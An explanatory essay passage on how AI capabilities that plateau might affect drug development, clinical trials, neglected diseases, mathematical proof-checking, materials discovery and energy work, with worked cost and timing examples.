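People inside a field often disagree about what it is short of. Many biologists have doubted that AI could help them much, because it cannot supply better data. Amodei accepts that poor data hold biology back, but he thinks that many more talented, creative researchers could make its major discoveries come ten or more times as fast. His reasons work as tests for other fields. More intelligence should help if the same few people keep making the major discoveries (which would suggest skill rather than luck), if small, poorly funded projects have succeeded, and if someone could have made the discoveries years earlier with the knowledge available. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR,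 but took another 25 years to put it to use. These tests mostly cover the discovery stage, though, and a field that is short of ideas at first can be short of time or money later.

The fourth question rarely arises in laboratory science, but it can decide the outcome when a cause has opponents. A charity that helps tenants challenge unfair evictions might use AI to prepare ten times as many cases, while landlords' lawyers use the same tools to prepare their replies. If the court still hears 20 cases a week, tenants will win more often only if the tools help the charity more than the landlords, for instance because the charity previously had no lawyers. If landlords can afford better tools or can file more eviction claims, tenants could end up worse off.

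The answers sort the effects of AI into four groups:

| Effect on the cause | Pattern of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated | AI supplies what is scarce, and later steps can absorb more | Screening for tuberculosis where clinics have room for more patients |
| Cheapened | AI lowers the cost, but a step it can't shorten sets the date | A bridge coating that needs six years outdoors |
| Unchanged | AI neither supplies what is scarce nor saves much money | A clinic that diagnoses patients well but has no drugs |
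| Made worse | Extra output overloads the next step, or opponents gain more | An open-source project whose volunteers must review many poor contributions |

Each label compares a cause's progress with what it would have been without the tools. One cause can have several labels, because AI may speed up its research but not its politics. The bridge project is 72% cheaper and 3.6 years faster, so it is better to state savings in money and time separately where there is evidence for each. A label can also change without any progress in AI. If the tuberculosis district doubled its clinic and laboratory capacity, the screening tool would add 60 patients a week instead of 10.

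## Medical research and the search for cures

A new drug can take up to 15 years and $2.6 billion to develop, according to Journal of Medicinal Chemistry figures cited in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Existing AI can take a year or two off the early work, but it has barely shortened the trials in people that make up most of the later work. If AI plateaued, its effect on medicine would therefore depend largely on how far better drug candidates can make up for slow trials. For some diseases, it would also depend on whether anyone will pay to develop the drug.

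### From target to patient

Drug developers usually start by choosing a target, a molecule in the body whose behaviour they want to change. They design a compound that acts on it, test the compound in cells and animals, and then run three phases of human trials. If regulators approve the drug, somebody still has to make it and get it to patients.

The estimate below of the usual time for drug discovery comes from Singh (2026), *AI in drug discovery*. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces the official American figures for the size, length and pass rates of trials. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), an essay by Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for faster trials, gives the phase 3 failure rate.

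| Step | Typical time and failure rate | What existing AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Target choice and molecule design | Three to four years | Searches data for targets, then designs and ranks molecules |
| Animal tests | Time varies; results often fail to carry over to people | Predicts some problems in advance, but cannot replace the tests |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months; 30% fail | Drafts documents and manages data |
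| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to two years; 67% fail | Helps choose hospitals and match patients to trials |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, in 300 to 3,000 patients | One to four years; 42% fail | The same, plus simulations that try to forecast the result |
| Approval | About six months under the fastest standard review | Drafts the application |
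| Manufacture and delivery | Lasts as long as the drug is in use | Helps with planning, but cannot staff a clinic |

These rates imply that about 13% of drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. That is close to the 12% approval rate in KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* and a little above Teslo's 10%. The official American pass rate for phase 3 is much lower, at 25–30%, and using it would reduce the overall pass rate to 6–7%.

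AI helps most in the early stages of drug development. Dattani and Trefethen, who host the podcast Hard Drugs, expect it to do best where researchers already have plenty of clean, structured data, as they do for protein structures. They are also hopeful about using it to find new uses for old drugs. In the 1990s, researchers tested xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease. It did little for patients' thinking but reduced their hallucinations, and the researchers shelved it because it upset the stomach. Others later paired it with a second drug that blocks its effects outside the brain, and American regulators approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024. An AI system that had read all the available trial reports might have picked up on the reduced hallucinations decades earlier, if the xanomeline report was among them.

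Even if AI designs proteins faster, researchers still have to do the laboratory work. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, puts the price of synthetic DNA at about $0.10 a letter, and that price has not fallen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids requires 3,000 letters of DNA. A model could propose a thousand such proteins overnight, but the DNA to make them would cost about $300,000.

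A bigger problem is that results in animals are a poor guide to results in people. Jack Scannell, who studies the falling productivity of drug research, argues in an interview with Lubroth that AI trained on data from poor biological models only produces wrong answers faster. *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (City News Service, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt made a similar point at an industry meeting in Shanghai, where he said that chemists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

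One step of medical research has already become far cheaper. McCarty notes that the cost of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, a roughly 140,000-fold drop. KSL reports that the share of drug candidates that win approval hardly changed over the same period. Cheap sequencing did lead to useful drugs, but it did not make the average candidate much more likely to work.

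### Trials of AI-designed drugs

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is the best test so far of AI in drug discovery, because AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The target is TNIK, an enzyme involved in the scarring. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the team went from target to a candidate for formal animal testing in about 18 months, then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

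Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested the drug for 12 weeks in 71 patients, who received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo. The primary endpoint, the main outcome a trial is meant to measure, was the share of patients with at least one adverse event, which was 72–83% in the drug groups and 71% on placebo. The encouraging result was for a secondary endpoint, forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 ml in the 17 patients on placebo.

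Chance could explain much of that gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from 11 to 186 ml for the drug and from −116 to 76 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from those figures gives a difference of 119 ml, with an interval from about −10 to 245 ml, so the trial does not quite rule out the possibility that the drug had no effect. The 60 mg group did best of the three, and singling out the best group tends to exaggerate a benefit.

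A phase 3 trial should settle the question. City News Service reports that the first patients received the drug in September 2026. The trial will treat 320 people at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks, with the decline in forced vital capacity as its main endpoint, and should run until the end of 2029. Each patient is treated for only a year, so recruitment and other work presumably account for most of the trial's three years or more. The trial will last about twice as long as it took to get from target to candidate.

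Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has the strongest late-stage results. According to BioSpace's *Takeda's $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*, Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion and enrolled more than 1,800 adults in two phase 3 trials. Takeda (2026) reported that after 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11–13% on placebo and 30–32% on apremilast, an older pill. Adverse events were also more common on zasocitinib (62%) than on placebo (47%). Farheen's *Takeda Reports Phase 3 Win for Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* describes a separate trial of 606 patients in which zasocitinib beat deucravacitinib, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. Takeda expects a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the first quarter of 2027.

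AI deserves only part of the credit for zasocitinib. BioSpace describes the drug as designed with AI, but AIAIAI.FYI notes that this label is disputed and that Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Deucravacitinib acts on the same protein, TYK2, so zasocitinib's advantage comes from the molecule rather than a new target. AI contributed more to rentosertib, but there is far stronger evidence that zasocitinib works.

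By October 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and several candidates had failed. Bilodeau gives the example of VRG50635, which Verge Genomics identified with AI as a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The drug did not get beyond an early-stage trial.

Success rates for AI-designed drugs as a group look better than average, but they are based on few drugs. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1 trials 80–90% of the time and phase 2 trials about 40% of the time. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that companies built around AI have a 45% pass rate in phase 2, compared with 29% for the whole industry. If the 2024 rates held and phase 3 results were average, about 20% of candidates would get through all three phases.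 Even Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, says that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate, because too few have completed late-stage development.

### What a higher success rate would save

Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, and each candidate costs an illustrative $20 million in phase 1, $60 million in phase 2 and $250 million in phase 3.

1. At 10%, a company has to start trials of 100 candidates to get ten approved drugs. If 60 reach phase 2 and 20 reach phase 3, the trials cost $10.6 billion, or $1.06 billion per approved drug.
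2. At 20%, it needs only 50 candidates. If 35 reach phase 2 and 15 reach phase 3, the trials cost $6.85 billion, or $685 million per approved drug.
3. The company needs half as many candidates, but the cost per drug falls by only 35%, because every successful drug still has to go through the expensive final phase.
4. Each successful drug spends as long in trials as before.

A higher success rate could still bring forward the first treatment for a disease that has none. If companies test five unrelated candidates at the same time, the chance that at least one works is 41% at the lower rate and 67% at the higher one. When all five fail, patients have to wait for another round, which may take a decade.

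To shorten the trials themselves, developers have to recruit patients faster or measure results sooner. They can sometimes measure sooner with a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Bone density, for example, can stand in for fractures. Suppose a drug for a chronic disease needs ten years of trials and review:

| Change | Set-up and recruitment | Treatment and follow-up | Review | Total |
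|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| Success rate doubles | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| Recruitment takes half as long | 2 years | 5 years | 1 year | 8 years |
| A surrogate shortens follow-up | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year | 7 years |
| Faster recruitment and a surrogate | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year | 5 years |

Slow trials can hold back drug development even when the candidates are good, as in osteoporosis. Teslo notes that tests in a particular kind of laboratory rat predict how bones will respond so well that 84% of osteoporosis drugs succeed in phase 3. Yet only two such drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

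Investors respond to shorter trials. In a 2015 study that Teslo cites, blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. Regulators accepted quick surrogate endpoints in about 92% of blood cancer approvals and about half of solid tumour approvals. The two kinds of cancer differ in other ways, so surrogate endpoints may not explain the whole funding gap.

A surrogate can also mislead. Novartis's drug pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle in the blood that carries cholesterol, but KSL reports that it did not cut the risk of a major heart attack or stroke in a late-stage trial. If regulators had accepted the blood test as proof, they would have approved an ineffective drug. This risk is one reason validating surrogates is slow. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density qualified as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials, though Teslo blames much of the delay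 on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque process.

AI plays a small part in clinical trials so far. Singh notes that in December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies. Start-ups also simulate whole trials to forecast which drugs will fail. KSL reports that one of them, BioinvestGPT, correctly predicted five of six recent results, but wrongly expected pelacarsen to succeed. Guessing by coin toss would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so this is only a promising start. If such forecasts proved reliable, companies could drop weak drugs before paying for a trial.

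Changing the rules could save more time, without AI. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator. Teslo's industry contacts told her that sites there begin dosing patients about twice as fast as sites in the United States.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Research would have to move at least ten times as fast, which Benjamin Jones estimates would require AI to take over about half of researchers' own work. Amodei assumes much stronger AI than the reference case allows, so his prediction doesn't apply if AI plateaus.

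Part of Amodei's reasoning still applies. He thinks a few broadly useful tools, such as CRISPR and mRNA vaccines, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Frozen AI could help people find more of them, and each would keep speeding up other research for years. McCarty agrees that such tools matter, but wants scientists to work on the physical side too, for example by developing cheaper DNA and faster-growing laboratory bacteria. One species from a salt marsh doubles every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time the usual *E. coli* takes.

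Amodei has also suggested that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed, because patients still have to enrol and their bodies still need time to respond. A reader of her essay, published by Asimov Press, counters that if a drug left every patient perfectly healthy within months, nobody would need 15 years of studies.

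A more effective drug can be tested in a smaller trial, because a larger benefit is easier to detect. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the size of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Zasocitinib worked so much better than placebo that 20 patients in each group would almost certainly have been enough to show it. Takeda needed many more to compare it with other drugs and to look for side effects. A programme needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one person in 1,000. A more effective drug can therefore reduce the number of patients needed to show that it works much more than the number needed to show that it is safe. Frozen AI also seems unlikely to produce many drugs with such dramatic benefits.

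Dattani and Trefethen spread the blame more widely. Besides gaps in biological understanding, they discuss:

- animal models that don't resemble human disease
- slow evidence of benefit in people
- unproven biomarkers, the measurable signs of disease that might serve as surrogates
- rare side effects
- difficult manufacturing
- expensive delivery
- weak financial incentives
- lack of public trust
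- lack of ambition

Almost all of these obstacles would remain after fifteen years of using AI that doesn't improve. AI is most likely to help with understanding, biomarkers and recruitment, where much of the work is sorting information. It would do little about manufacturing or incentives, which Trefethen says would remain obstacles even if AI became far more capable. Trust could rise or fall, depending on whether chatbots give people better medical information.

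In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the world economy is too small to support the medicine that would extend lives past 120. Nobody could have built an MRI scanner in 1925, however large the research budget, because there was no reliable supply of liquid helium, no radio equipment sensitive enough and no cheap computer. Penicillin was discovered in 1928 but was little used outside laboratories until wartime investment in the 1940s made mass production possible.

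If they are right, a plateau would hold back the most ambitious medicine. They accept that deploying more of today's AI would bring at most incremental improvements, and an economy 16–19% larger would still be much the same economy. But their company, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the view that medicine needs more capable AI. Their penicillin example also supports a different conclusion, because the missing factories came from a targeted programme rather than decades of general growth, and a government could pay for a similar programme during a plateau.

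The argument is weakest for diseases that the world can already treat. According to Trefethen, Egypt cut its hepatitis C rate from more than 10% to close to zero within a few years by screening and treating people. Egypt didn't need a larger world economy or more capable AI to do this.

### Alzheimer's disease and ageing

Scientists still disagree about what causes Alzheimer's disease. Many blame amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Critics suspect it is a harmless by-product, but Schneider-Joseph argues against this view in *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis*. Existing anti-amyloid drugs slow the disease only modestly. Guth (2026) argues that drugs aimed at other targets have failed too, in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*.

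AriBio's Alzheimer's drug AR1001 had similarly mixed phase 3 results in November 2026. It slowed decline by 31% in patients taking no other Alzheimer's treatment, according to The Biotech Times' *AriBio's AR1001 hits Phase 3 endpoint in Alzheimer's monotherapy* (2026). The effect was not statistically significant in the wider group of patients, so the drug may work for some people, or the better result may be partly luck.

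AI can suggest new causes and search genetic data and brain scans for patterns, but much of the data needed to settle the dispute over causes does not exist. The newsletter Transformer points out that this data can accumulate only as fast as people age. It adds that AI is best at problems involving single molecules, which are the furthest removed from common diseases of old age. The brain is also hard to measure safely and hard to get drugs into.

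If AI found a good candidate in 2028, and trials and review took ten years, patients would get the drug in 2038. A second candidate based on the results of the first trial would almost certainly arrive after 2041. Fifteen years therefore allows about one full round of learning from large trials, which is a reason to test several unrelated ideas at once. Trefethen has written posts called *AI will not suddenly lead to an Alzheimer's cure* and *AI could help lead to an Alzheimer's cure*, and in a plateau both titles could be right. AI would make the search cheaper and that one round more likely to succeed, but it would shorten the round very little.

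Research on ageing has even slower feedback. Researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades to prove that a treatment lengthens life, so a trial that began in 2027 could easily outlast the plateau. A reliable surrogate measure of ageing would help more than another promising molecule, but researchers can't fully validate such a measure without waiting to see how long people live.

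A more practical approach is to treat one age-related disease at a time. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the company found rentosertib through its research on the biology of ageing. It chose to test the drug on pulmonary fibrosis, where a year of treatment is enough to measure the effect. A successful trial would show that the drug treats pulmonary fibrosis, but not whether it slows ageing.

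### Antibiotics, malaria and tuberculosis

AI is much better suited to developing antibiotics. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, so a laboratory can quickly test whether a compound kills it, and patients with an acute infection usually recover or get worse within days or weeks. The difficulty is commercial, because doctors have to use a new antibiotic sparingly to prevent resistance, which limits what its maker earns. The physician Emilia Javorsky, whom Marcus cites, calls this a problem of incentives, not science.

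Suppose a new antibiotic costs $1 billion to bring to market and doctors reserve it for 20,000 patients a year, at $2,500 each.

1. Sales bring in $50 million a year, or $500 million over ten years. The company loses $500 million.
2. AI cuts the development cost by $200 million. The company still loses $300 million, so it does not start.
3. Governments offer a fixed annual fee for access to the drug, however little of it they use. With AI, a fee of $30 million a year for ten years covers the loss. Without AI, the fee would have to be $50 million.

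AI makes the remedy cheaper in this case, but patients won't benefit until someone pays the fee. More molecules wouldn't help, because each would incur the same loss.

Vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis have a similar problem, since most of the people who need them live in poor countries. The World Health Organization already recommends two malaria vaccines, though both give only partial protection. The only widely used tuberculosis vaccine, BCG, is about a century old and protects adults poorly.

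Researchers testing a vaccine also have to wait for people to fall ill. Suppose a trial needs 100 cases to show clearly whether the vaccine works, ignoring the cases it prevents. If 3 people in 1,000 develop tuberculosis each year, researchers have to follow about 11,000 people for three years. If one child in four catches malaria each year, 400 children provide enough cases in one year. AI could help find districts where tuberculosis is more common, and at 6 cases in 1,000, the trial would need half as many people. An uncommon disease would still require a large and expensive trial, with little prospect of profit.

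Dattani sees more scientific potential for AI in neglected diseases than in many common ones, because neglected diseases often have a single cause, such as one parasite, and few people have studied them. The lack of research also leaves AI with little data to learn from. Funding genetic sequencing, surveys of drug resistance and better records of who falls ill would make existing models more useful, even without changes to the models themselves.

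The history of malaria drugs shows that a buyer can matter more than a faster search. In the 1960s, as older drugs were losing their effect during the Vietnam War, China set up a secret project to find a replacement. Tu Youyou, one of its scientists, went through more than 2,000 traditional recipes, tested dozens of preparations and isolated artemisinin from sweet wormwood. A modern language model could do much of that reading in an afternoon, but the tests in animals and people would still take years. Those tests happened because a government wanted the drug badly enough to pay for them.

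## Science, climate and energy

Drug trials are slow because nobody can tell whether a drug works without giving it to patients and waiting. Ideas in other fields can be much easier to check. A computer can check a formal proof in a day, and forecasters learn within a week whether they were right about next week's weather. But chemists have to make a proposed material before they can test it, and a government learns how well a carbon tax works only after passing one. Existing AI can produce proposals in many fields faster than people can examine them, so its value during a plateau depends heavily on how hard they are to check.

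### Mathematics

Computers can now do much of the checking of mathematical proofs. Mathematicians translate a proof into Lean, a programming language that breaks an argument into tiny logical steps, and a small program called the kernel verifies each step. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

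On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems, 127 of them with accompanying Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company gave its agents about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover roughly one in eleven. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

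Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs by late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

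A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was checked much faster. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He had developed it with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, using several independent checkers. Five days after the announcement, Alpöge's colleagues published a version of about 76,000 lines. These results came from AI systems of autumn 2026, so the reference case would include this ability from the start.

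A computer-checked proof can still differ from the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one.

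The code may also prove less than the announcement claims. OpenAI said in October that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the released proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem doesn't accept without further properties. Lean also can't check whether a proof credits the work it draws on. Experts told Scientific American that two of OpenAI's most exciting earlier results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them.

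Understanding the proofs takes longest. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a 265-page account of the Riemann proof for human readers was still incomplete in late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, had simplified his own work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof (72news.ru, *FT*, 2026).

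### Weather, proteins and materials

Weather forecasts are also easy to check, because thousands of instruments record the weather when the forecast date arrives. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on 39 years of reconstructed past weather. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025.

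AI models do worse on weather that has no precedent in their training data. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that conventional physics-based models were still better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Those are often the forecasts that matter most. During a plateau, forecasters could retrain the AI models on each new year's data and run them beside conventional ones, and poor countries could afford forecasts that once needed a supercomputer. Farmers and others would still have to receive the forecasts in time to act.

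Predicted protein structures take longer to check, and a laboratory may spend months confirming one. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) treat AlphaFold's predictions as hypotheses that speed up experiments without replacing them. The best evidence of an effect on later research comes from Hill and Stein (2026), as described by Bazzichi and colleagues. After AlphaFold2 appeared, basic research increased on proteins that had lacked a known structure, relative to proteins that already had one. AlphaFold2 therefore seems to have drawn scientists towards neglected proteins. Much work remains before this basic research could produce a new medicine or a useful enzyme.

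Materials science has had the most bitter dispute over checking AI's results. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) used DeepMind's GNoME to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that mixed and heated powders, analysed the products by X-ray and chose its next recipe. They reported that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

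*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the A-Lab's evidence and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The paper argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds, with atoms mixed at random over positions that the prediction had kept separate. The automated X-ray analysis could not reliably distinguish these mixed structures from the predicted ones. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

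The A-Lab did show that robots can make many inorganic powders without human help. But a stable crystal is only a candidate for a useful material, and somebody still has to find out whether it conducts, how long it lasts and whether a factory could make it cheaply. Claims about AI's effect on materials research as a whole also need care. A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials, but MIT, where he had been a student, said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

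### Whether AI could slow science

More candidates and more papers do not necessarily mean more progress. *Could AI slow science?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, begins with what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of scientific papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by most available measures progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, 90% of the discoveries behind the 1970 Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015.

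One explanation is that the easy discoveries have already been made. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this is the main reason, because new tools keep opening new fields. They put more weight on scientists' limited attention. When papers multiply, scientists rely on well-known work and are more likely to overlook unusual ideas. Universities also reward people for the number of papers they publish, so a risky project that might yield one paper in five years is a poor career move. AI that makes papers easier to produce would worsen both problems.

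They add three ways in which AI could do harm even if overproduction is not to blame:

- It spreads mistakes. Researchers had already found errors from machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields before generative AI.
- It can prolong bad theories. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well, by adding small circles to their orbits, and better predictions alone would not have corrected them.
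- It can solve problems without anyone learning from the solution. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that others left the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained.

Thurston's experience helps explain why 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to OpenAI's methods in an open letter in September 2026. They feared that AI companies would close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding.

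The argument is weakest in how it measures progress, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede. The Nobel figures, for instance, could mean that committees take longer to recognise great work. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that the essay describes AI like that of July 2025, whereas the promises of rapid progress concern very different future systems. That objection would be much weaker if AI plateaued, although the systems of autumn 2026 are a good deal more capable than those of July 2025.

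Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the largest test in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. The researchers then mapped papers by topic, with similar topics close together, and found that batches of AI-assisted papers were spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22% less in AI-assisted research.

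These results give only modest support to the worry about narrowing. Productive scientists in well-funded laboratories may have adopted AI sooner, so the threefold difference in output doesn't measure AI's effect on their work. The 4.63% compares AI research with other research, which doesn't mean that science as a whole narrowed by that much. Most of the period also came before language models, when AI was useful mainly on topics with large datasets. Hill and Stein's protein study is evidence against narrowing.

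Economic theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms first use AI to combine more distant ideas. Once AI does enough of the research, rivals overtake each invention so quickly that firms switch to smaller, safer steps. Joshua Gans, whose models they review, reaches nearly the opposite result. In his models, moderately capable AI makes routine extensions of existing knowledge easy, and only very capable AI leads scientists to attempt more novel work. If Gans is right, a plateau in AI capability could leave scientists with AI that favours routine work.

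In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested research quality directly by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went similarly. Two cases can't support a general rule, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. Still, machine learning should be one of the easier fields for AI to work in alone, because experiments are cheap and feedback is quick.

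### Whether AI can also do the checking

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI can also ease bottlenecks in science, such as checking results. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. By 9 November the company could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The start-up Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result that spans tens of thousands of pages and that no single person had fully understood. In the process, it reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Faster checking lets mathematicians build on AI's results without first reading every line, and it helps correct the older literature.

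Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help find errors, and mention projects that already search papers for them. Outside mathematics, AI can rerun an analysis, test the code and flag inconsistent statistics. But it can't determine from a paper's text whether a powder made at the A-Lab in Berkeley contained a new compound. The lab already used automated evaluation, which its critics found unreliable. Automated checking therefore helps most where the paper contains everything needed to check the claim, or where someone has already made good measurements.

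A plateau in AI capabilities might make it easier for science to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor expect scientific institutions to catch up with AI in the long run. Fifteen years with roughly the same tools would give journals and funders time to demand shared code and stop judging researchers by how many papers they publish, though they might not do either.

### Batteries, catalysts and fusion

Power stations and steelworks last for decades, so much of the work that would cut emissions in the 2040s, including inventing new technologies, has to start well before then. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in its *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023) that about 35% of the emission cuts needed in 2050 would have to come from technologies not yet on the market.

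AI has shortened a physical test in battery research. Finding out how long a battery lasts normally means charging and draining it until it wears out. Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, trained a model to predict a battery's lifetime from its first 100 cycles and used a second program to choose which charging method to try next. They searched 224 methods in 16 days, whereas testing every one to the end would have taken more than 500 days. Like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, early prediction could mislead if a new type of battery wore out differently.

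AI saves less time on catalysts, the materials that speed up reactions such as splitting water to make hydrogen. It can rank thousands of candidates without slow quantum-mechanical calculations, but engineers still have to run the best ones for thousands of hours to see whether they break down.

In fusion research, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained an AI controller in simulation and then used it to shape the superheated gas inside an experimental reactor in Lausanne. Better control removes one obstacle, but a power plant would also need a fuel supply, walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, and investors willing to pay for the first few plants. In Benjamin Jones's terms, AI does some of the tasks extremely well, but most of the budget still goes to the others.

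### Grids, permits and carbon prices

Most of the remaining work is building things engineers already know how to build. In 2006 developers proposed SunZia, a power line of about 550 miles to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, but construction didn't begin until 2023. Official reviews, lawsuits and arguments over the route took up much of the time between. Suppose a similar project needs five years for permits, including one year of writing documents, and three years for construction. If AI made the writing five times faster, the project would take 7.2 years instead of 8.

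AI can help existing power lines carry more electricity. A line can safely carry more when wind cools it, and software can calculate how much more from weather data. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimates that AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity this way. Operators can install such tools in months, so this is one of the few parts of grid expansion that existing AI could clearly accelerate.

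Opponents of construction have the same tools as developers. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that a British service called Objector was using AI to help people write objections to planning applications. If planning officers have to answer every objection, AI could lengthen the queue by making both applications and objections easier to write.

Carbon pricing has even less to gain from AI. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025* found that carbon taxes and trading schemes covered about 28% of global emissions. AI can help monitor emissions and model the effects of a tax, but economists have recommended carbon prices for decades, and governments that have not adopted them are not held back by a lack of analysis.

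### Emissions saved and electricity used

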